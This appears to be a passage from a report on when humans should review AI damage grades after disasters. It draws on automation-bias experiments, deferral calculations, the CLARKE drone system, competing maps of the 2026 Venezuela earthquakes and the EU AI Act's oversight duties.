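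*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested part of this arrangement in radiography. Readers interpreted each image, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 for students). These losses are much smaller than those in the mammography experiment, where the suggestion accompanied the image from the start, but the readers and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. The losses also show that answering before seeing the AI's feedback doesn't fully protect reviewers who can revise their answer later. It is safer to keep the first answer on record and give disagreements to someone else.

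Hiding only the machine's doubtful answers is a weaker version of this remedy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 259 clinicians deciding how to treat patients with breathing failure. On the cases the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong answer. Replacing that answer with a message that the AI was deferring to them restored part of the lost accuracy. But the clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI.

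Every clinician in that group had to confirm that they understood the message before continuing. A reviewer of damage maps may likewise take a missing grade as a sign that nothing is wrong, even after reading an explanation that it isn't one.

A second opinion is most useful when the reviewers work separately. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues compared teams of three who searched independently and took a majority vote with teams in which each member corrected the previous member's work. The independent teams had slightly higher precision at finding panels, by 0.03. Recall did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, or between teams and individuals. More reviewers reduced false detections without clearly finding more of the missed panels, though with only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

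A team could find more damage by flagging an image if either of two reviewers marks it. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of the images of damaged areas, both will miss only 4%. But if each wrongly flags 5% of the images of undamaged areas, together they will wrongly flag almost 10%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because dark or blurred images tend to mislead both reviewers, and neither can see damage that the image doesn't show.

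*Looks Can be Deceiving* recommends group discussion over individual review alone and advises putting more of the effort into low-resolution images. It doesn't report how long its committee took, and a discussion uses several people's time at once. Reserving discussion for images on which two independent reviewers disagree would take less of their time. The xBD satellite project limited expert review to a random 4% of its labels, though all of them had a basic check for obvious errors.

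**Planted test images.** The team mixes in images with known answers and tells reviewers when they get one wrong. This measures errors and can also counter the prevalence effect if damage is common among the planted images. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images were planted ones with feedback, and the rest were unlabelled images in which a fifth of the cells were cancerous. When a fifth of the planted cells were also cancerous, individual participants missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When half of the planted cells were cancerous, participants missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

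Planted images can also help correct the combined answers. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers adjusted each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers and adjusted the average again, using the planted images to set α and β in this formula:

ln(new p / (1 − new p)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, an average of 35% becomes 59%, which moves the image from "no" to "yes". When a fifth of the planted images showed cancer, this procedure cut the group's misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for groups that voted yes or no. False alarms were about 3%. Adjusting only the individual answers, without the second adjustment, left the group missing more than half of the cancerous cells.

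At the Dorian pace, collecting nine opinions on each of the 29,136 images would take a disaster team 378 hours, before adding any planted images. Planting one image in ten is more realistic, and the team could prepare the planted images before the storm, using images from earlier disasters with carefully checked labels. They should include scenes the classifier tends to miss, such as floods at night, and reviewers should see them without a machine grade that gives the answer away.

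## Choosing what to automate and what to review

Reviewers make mistakes and have limited time, so a team might reasonably consider full automation. The argument for it has five premises, each partly true: people can't check so many images, checking delays the results, few people are qualified to do it, models keep improving, and review adds little.

### The case for full automation

When there are too many buildings for people to check them all, they can still check a well-chosen part. After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, Microsoft's lab mapped about 72,000 buildings along the coast, according to *HASTE*. At ten seconds a building, one person would need 200 hours to check them all. But the model flagged only 8,400 as damaged, and three people could check those in a day.

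Review also takes less time than uploading the images. In the May 2026 drone exercise, CLARKE took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade the buildings and roads in each mission, while the upload took about an hour, even though the wireless networks were intact. The missions covered 36 buildings on average, so a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would have added six minutes. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* recommends running the model in the field to avoid the upload. If teams do that, review could become the main delay, because the person who checks the grades works at a base, not with the drone crew.

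Qualified reviewers are scarce. According to the same paper, checking CLARKE takes more than "a casual glance at the output" and requires a data manager skilled in machine learning. Texas A&M (2025) offered emergency managers a two-hour online course that required no knowledge of AI and taught them to interpret the system's maps, but this kind of training adds users, not specialist reviewers. However, many checks don't need a specialist. The Maryland volunteers, for example, could tell a storm-track map from a picture of a wrecked house. A team can save its specialist for problems that affect a whole scene, such as misplaced footprints.

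Better models weaken the case for review only after someone has measured their errors in conditions like those of the current disaster. Such measurements can be hard to get. CLARKE, for example, used an Attention U-Net in 2024, but the version in the 2026 exercise combines a vision transformer with a component called UperNet. When Manzini and colleagues compared eight designs, the better of two versions of that combination had a macro F1 of 0.372, against the U-Net's 0.554. The developers have presumably improved it since, but the exercise included too little damage to produce a comparable score.

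How much review helps depends on the error. A second look at the same image can't reveal a crushed ground floor that is invisible from above, and automation bias can lead reviewers to approve wrong grades. But the Dorian volunteers rejected 74% of the system's damage flags, and researchers caught the invalid grades from Dekle Beach before anyone used them. These results are a reason to keep reviewers and direct them to errors they can see.

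### The case for review

Disasters often produce images unlike those a model was trained on. CLARKE's training collection, for example, contains no complete undamaged scene, because agencies usually send drones where they expect damage. When crews flew over intact industrial and commercial sites in the exercise, the system labelled a long factory "un-classified" although it had no obvious damage. Shadows in early-morning and late-afternoon images caused similar errors. A person can recognise these errors without having seen the same kind of scene before.

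Unfamiliar conditions don't justify checking every building. A problem with the terrain, light or resolution tends to affect many grades in a scene, so checking a sample from each scene would often reveal it. An isolated error, such as one apartment complex drawn as a single footprint, could fall outside the sample.

Missed damage is another reason for review, since people may die if a collapse is missed, while a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary trip. Reviewers can't find missed damage by checking only the flagged images. They would also have to look through images graded "none", where damage is rare and they are most likely to overlook it. An agency that justifies review by the danger of missed damage should make sure that somebody checks these images, even though the work is tedious.

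Review can also make someone accountable for the map. In the exercise's workflow, there is usually no direct contact between drone crews, the data manager and emergency managers. The finished maps go to a shared location that potentially anyone in the incident command can open. The data manager may be the last person able to notice wrong grades, so it makes sense for a named person to approve each map. That person needs time to examine it, because approval without examination would make the map seem more reliable than it is. If nobody can check a map, the team should label it as unchecked.

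### A rule for deciding what to review

A deferral rule can weigh these considerations against each other. A team should review an item when the expected loss from an unchecked error exceeds the cost of review, including any delay:

P(error) × loss from the error > cost of looking + cost of delay

It helps to measure all the costs in "looks", where one look is the cost of having one person view one image. In the Dorian images that experts judged, about one in four flagged images showed damage, as did one in 28 of those graded "none". If review causes no delay and always corrects the error, the rule gives these thresholds:

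| System's answer | Chance that it is wrong | Review if the error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 74% | 1.4 looks |
| No damage | 3.6% | 28 looks |

Twenty-eight reviews at ten seconds each take less than five minutes. If an image is the only sign of a badly damaged house, missing it almost certainly does more harm than spending those five minutes. By this calculation, people should have reviewed both groups.

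Reviewers' own mistakes raise the threshold. If they find a share *r* of the damage the system missed, the threshold for images graded "none" becomes 28 / *r*. That is 35 looks for a reviewer who finds 80% of the missed damage and 72 for one who finds 39%, the rate at which participants in the experiment on general tasks rejected wrong suggestions. If the image doesn't show the damage, *r* is zero and reviewing it isn't worthwhile, so the team needs a photograph from the street or a visit.

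Delay can matter more. Suppose that holding back each result until someone checks it harms the response as much as spending ten looks would. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold for images graded "none" then rises from 28 looks to about 309. The team can avoid this delay by releasing the flagged images first and having people check the rest afterwards.

When reviewers can't cover both the flagged images and those graded "none", they should start with the group where each check prevents more expected harm. At the Dorian rates, checking a flagged image is 21 times as likely to reveal an error as checking one graded "none", so reviewers should start with the flagged images unless a miss does more than 21 times as much harm as a false alarm. In a survey of roof repairs, the flagged images might reasonably come first. In a search for people under rubble, a miss could easily be hundreds of times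 worse than a false alarm, and the images graded "none" should come first.

The damage rate among images graded "none" is uncertain because the experts didn't judge all of them. The table shows what the thresholds would be if the true rate were half or twice the observed one.

| Damage among images graded "none" | Review them if a miss costs more than | Review them before flagged images if a miss costs more than |
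|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 56 looks | 42 false alarms |
| 3.6% | 28 looks | 21 false alarms |
| 7.1% | 14 looks | 10 false alarms |

If the low and high rates were equally likely, the average would be 4.4%, slightly above the observed rate, and the threshold for reviewing these images would fall to about 22 looks. This kind of uncertainty is therefore a reason for a little more review. The Dorian team could have reduced it by checking a random sample of 300 images graded "none", which would have taken 26 minutes. The sample would have contained about five damaged images at the low rate and 21 at the high rate.

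A group average hides large differences between images. The Dorian system's miss rate was far higher for floods and dark scenes than overall, so those images deserve review even when a clear picture with the same grade does not. If the model's probabilities are reliable, the team can apply the rule to each image. An image with a 10% chance of showing damage is worth checking if a miss would be more than ten times as bad as the effort of a check, and one with a 0.5% chance only if a miss would be more than 200 times as bad.

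### From removing duplicates to sending help

Under the rule, removing duplicates is a good candidate for automation. Checking all 160,052 images that the Dorian system removed as duplicates would have taken the volunteers about 231 hours. Most mistakes would do little harm if the system keeps the removed files and another picture shows the same damage. Discarding the only photograph of a damaged building because it resembles another would be more serious. A reviewer could look for such mistakes in a sample of pairs just inside the distance threshold, where they are most likely.

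A relevance filter can also run without a reviewer checking each image. If the junk filter lost 4% of the damaged images during Dorian, as it did in its 2017 test, about 450 of the 42,187 images it discarded showed damage, or one in 95. A reviewer would find more than three times as many damaged images by checking the same number of images graded "none". However, this estimate depends on a test from earlier disasters, and a new filter needs its own audit.

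Ranking is safe to automate as long as someone reviews the whole list. A wrong grade then only delays an image, and the reviewer can correct it. But if the team stops after the images graded "mild", the ranking acts as a filter. Nobody sees any damaged images further down, so the threshold for reviewing images graded "none" applies.

Errors do more harm once a map is published, because many people may act on the same wrong grade and the team can't recall every copy. Checking the whole scene before release is therefore usually worth the time. For a map of 415 buildings, half an hour of checking averages about four seconds per building and is long enough to confirm the resolution, look for misplaced footprints and compare a sample of grades with the images. If responders need the map immediately, the team can release it marked as unchecked and send a corrected version later.

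Sending help usually requires evidence beyond an image, such as a call to someone nearby or a report from a crew, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. Suppose a crew is free, an image graded "severe" shows a street that is a two-hour round trip away, and nobody can review the image for two hours. At the Dorian rates, there is a 47% chance that the image shows no damage, so sending the crew wastes an expected 56 minutes of its time. Waiting delays help at a damaged site by an expected 64 minutes. If people may be trapped there, the delay matters far more than the crew's lost time, and the crew should leave at once. If a reviewer can look within a minute, the crew should wait for the answer. Urgent images should therefore go to the front of the review queue.

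This calculation assumes that the crew has nothing else to do. If it could go to a confirmed collapse instead, a wasted trip may also keep it from reaching people there. An incident commander, who knows where the other crews are, should decide where to send it, rather than the crew being sent automatically based on a severity grade.

### Three maps of the damage in Venezuela

Several damage maps appeared within days of the earthquakes of 24 June 2026, with different amounts of human checking. The table compares a radar estimate released by NASA, Microsoft's analysis, and the mapping by the European Union's Copernicus service.

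| | NASA radar estimate | Microsoft | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human part | Two researchers made the estimate, with no reported check of individual buildings | Analysts labelled examples to train a model for each scene | Experts interpreted the images |
| Timing | Radar data from 25 June, estimate in the news by 30 June | Work in the news on 2 July | Damage as mapped on 26 June |
| Area | The affected region, from Caracas to Puerto Cabello | About 210 square kilometres of the La Guaira coast | 13 areas, with a published count for part of Caraballeda |
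| Stated confidence | Preliminary and not validated | No accuracy figure, but a marker where scenes disagree | No accuracy figure with the published count |
| Field check | None before release | None reported | None reported |

Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Oregon State University produced the radar estimate. It put the number of buildings likely damaged or destroyed at 58,870, which Pandey (2026), in *Satellite Data*, reports as more than 58,000. Libertad Digital's *La NASA estima en casi 59.000 los edificios destruidos en Venezuela* (2026) describes damage from Caracas to Puerto Cabello, although its headline counts all of the buildings as destroyed. The researchers were more careful, saying in a statement carried by the disaster-news service RSOE EDIS that the estimate reflected "abrupt surface change consistent with damage" and that nobody had verified it on the ground. CNN Chile's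 *Unos 59.000 edificios resultaron afectados por los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026) included NASA's warning that the product was preliminary and not yet validated.

Experts on the ground in La Guaira later found conditions consistent with the satellite analysis but noted its limited ability to separate minor from severe damage, according to BBC News Mundo's *Satellite map shows scale of destruction in La Guaira* (2026). This is encouraging, but the article gives no error rate. It also places all of the nearly 59,000 buildings in La Guaira, while the other reports apply the figure to the whole affected region. Readers relying on the BBC's wording could greatly overestimate the damage in that state.

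Microsoft's analysis used five optical satellite scenes from three companies. Of about 72,000 buildings, the lab marked 3,000 as unknown because of cloud and 8,400 as damaged. González (2026), in *La tecnología geoespacial y la IA analizan los edificios afectados*, reports that two Venezuelan engineers, Guillermo Morales and Gustavo Hidalgo, helped from abroad. *HASTE* gives no precision, recall or confidence interval for this map, though it does for the lab's maps of Jamaica and Madagascar. Where two scenes gave different results for a building, the lab recorded the disagreement for later review. This is a simple form of deferral, but it works only where scenes overlap and someone does the review.

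Copernicus relied most on people. By 26 June, two days after the earthquakes, it had mapped 890 affected structures and 42 blocked or interrupted roads in one section of the coastal town of Caraballeda, according to EU Space's *Two earthquakes leave severe damage across northern Venezuela* (2026). Experts can therefore read images of a selected area quickly, but this result doesn't show how long all 13 areas took.

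The three building counts cover different areas and use different definitions of damage, so they can't show which method was most accurate. A fair comparison would match individual buildings in Caraballeda, which all three maps appear to include. Even if the maps agreed perfectly, the buildings could still have damage that was invisible from above. The official count of 855 buildings that RSOE EDIS also carried can't show which method was most accurate either, because the report doesn't give the area the count covers.

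Copernicus also processed the radar map of ground movement, which shows only movement towards or away from the satellite. ESA's *Ground displacement following Venezuela earthquakes* (2026) warns readers to treat the map as guidance because nobody had compared it with measurements on the ground.

International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026) has a more reassuring description of another product, a building damage map labelled "AI generated, Human validated". Space agencies supply images after disasters through the Charter, and the UN requested its help on 25 June. The listing omits who validated the map, whether they checked every building or a sample, and what they compared it with. Users need those details before they rely on the map, because "Human validated" could describe anything from a quick look at the image to an inspection of the buildings.

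Later assessments used satellite maps as one source among several. The World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2026) estimated direct damage at $19.6 billion, using data up to 13 July. Its team modelled the shaking and the value of the buildings, then adjusted the results using preliminary satellite assessments and damage reports from the government, aid agencies and local groups. An unchecked map can be useful for estimating a total because errors on individual buildings may partly cancel out, but a consistent tendency to miss damage would not cancel out.

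Deciding whether an individual building was safe to occupy or needed repairs required more detailed evidence than any of the three satellite maps could provide alone. According to Qehaja, UNDP's early analysis and the later surveys and inspections helped to make that distinction.

### What practitioners want and how CLARKE is used

Emergency managers seem less concerned about accuracy than researchers expected. Of the 91 practitioners that Manzini and colleagues trained, 21 answered a survey about whether they expected to use the system in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season:

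| Answer | Practitioners | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 43% |
| Maybe | 11 | 52% |
| No | 1 | 5% |

Those who answered the survey may have been more interested in the system than the 70 who didn't, so the results show interest but don't predict how many agencies will use it.

Practitioners cared less about accuracy than about making better decisions sooner and getting results in a usable format. DroneLife (2025) quotes Robin Murphy, one of CLARKE's developers, on agencies that ask for only a spreadsheet or only a map overlay. Practitioners may have shown little interest in accuracy because the course covered the system's limitations and the usual direction of its errors, not because they trusted the grades blindly. But if users seldom ask how accurate a map is, someone has to check it before it reaches them.

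CLARKE's developers, Manzini and colleagues, call human oversight "the only practical safeguard" in the near term, but consider checks by their own research team unsustainable. The two positions are compatible if agencies train their own reviewers or the system learns to identify its doubtful results. *Key Findings* still lists automatic warnings about such results as future work, so for now a rule for when CLARKE should defer to a reviewer would have to use error rates from past disasters.

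A data manager checks CLARKE's results before emergency managers receive them, looking for misaligned building footprints and signs that the model is performing poorly on an unfamiliar place or disaster. By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico had trained on CLARKE, according to Texas A&M University. The May exercise included it as standard procedure for 23 drone teams from Florida and Missouri, and Florida planned to use its building assessments in the 2026 hurricane season.

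In the exercise, one of the researchers was the data manager, so the results show that the workflow can run with an expert checking it, but not that an agency could do the checking alone. The data manager also knew nothing about the drone or the flight, which could make it harder to explain a strange result.

The road model's status is less clear to an outsider. *Key Findings* concluded in October 2026 that it was not ready for use in a disaster. In late November, Texas A&M University still described helping crews find routes around damaged roads as one of the system's functions. An agency should ask which parts of CLARKE are ready before relying on its routes, because a false report of a blocked road could send an ambulance on a longer route.

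### What the law requires

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems for uses that it lists as high-risk. One listed use is dispatching emergency first responders, including police, firefighters and medical aid, or prioritizing their dispatch. The category also covers systems that classify emergency calls or triage patients, but it does not mention damage maps.

Whether the category covers a damage ranking therefore depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A ranked list meant for deciding which collapsed building a rescue crew visits first would probably be covered, but a map meant for estimating debris or repair costs probably would not. An agency that turned such a map into a dispatch tool could take on a provider's duties itself.

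The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a person's assessment. Removing duplicate images fits that description well. A severity ranking is a harder case because it can affect who gets help first, even if a person makes the final decision.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires a design that allows people to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they don't have to check every grade before release. An agency could meet the oversight requirement with a well-designed deferral rule, but probably not with a reviewer who has no time to check the grades or no power to withhold a map.

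These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include emergency dispatch. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act covers systems sold or used in the EU and those whose output people use there, so it would not normally apply to a map that an American team makes for Florida.

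In the United States, FEMA requires visual confirmation for federal aid, so a fully automated count isn't enough. A county can still use a map that no one has checked to direct its own crews.

Developers could still face claims over a bad map. *Key Findings* warns that using CLARKE without human oversight may amount to negligent misrepresentation, which generally means carelessly giving false information to people who reasonably rely on it and suffer a loss. The paper's concern is that emergency managers form expectations about accuracy that developers have neither corrected nor limited. It cites a law textbook for this point, not a court ruling, so the risk is plausible but untested for damage maps. Stating clearly what a person did and did not check would make it harder to argue that the developer had misled the map's users.
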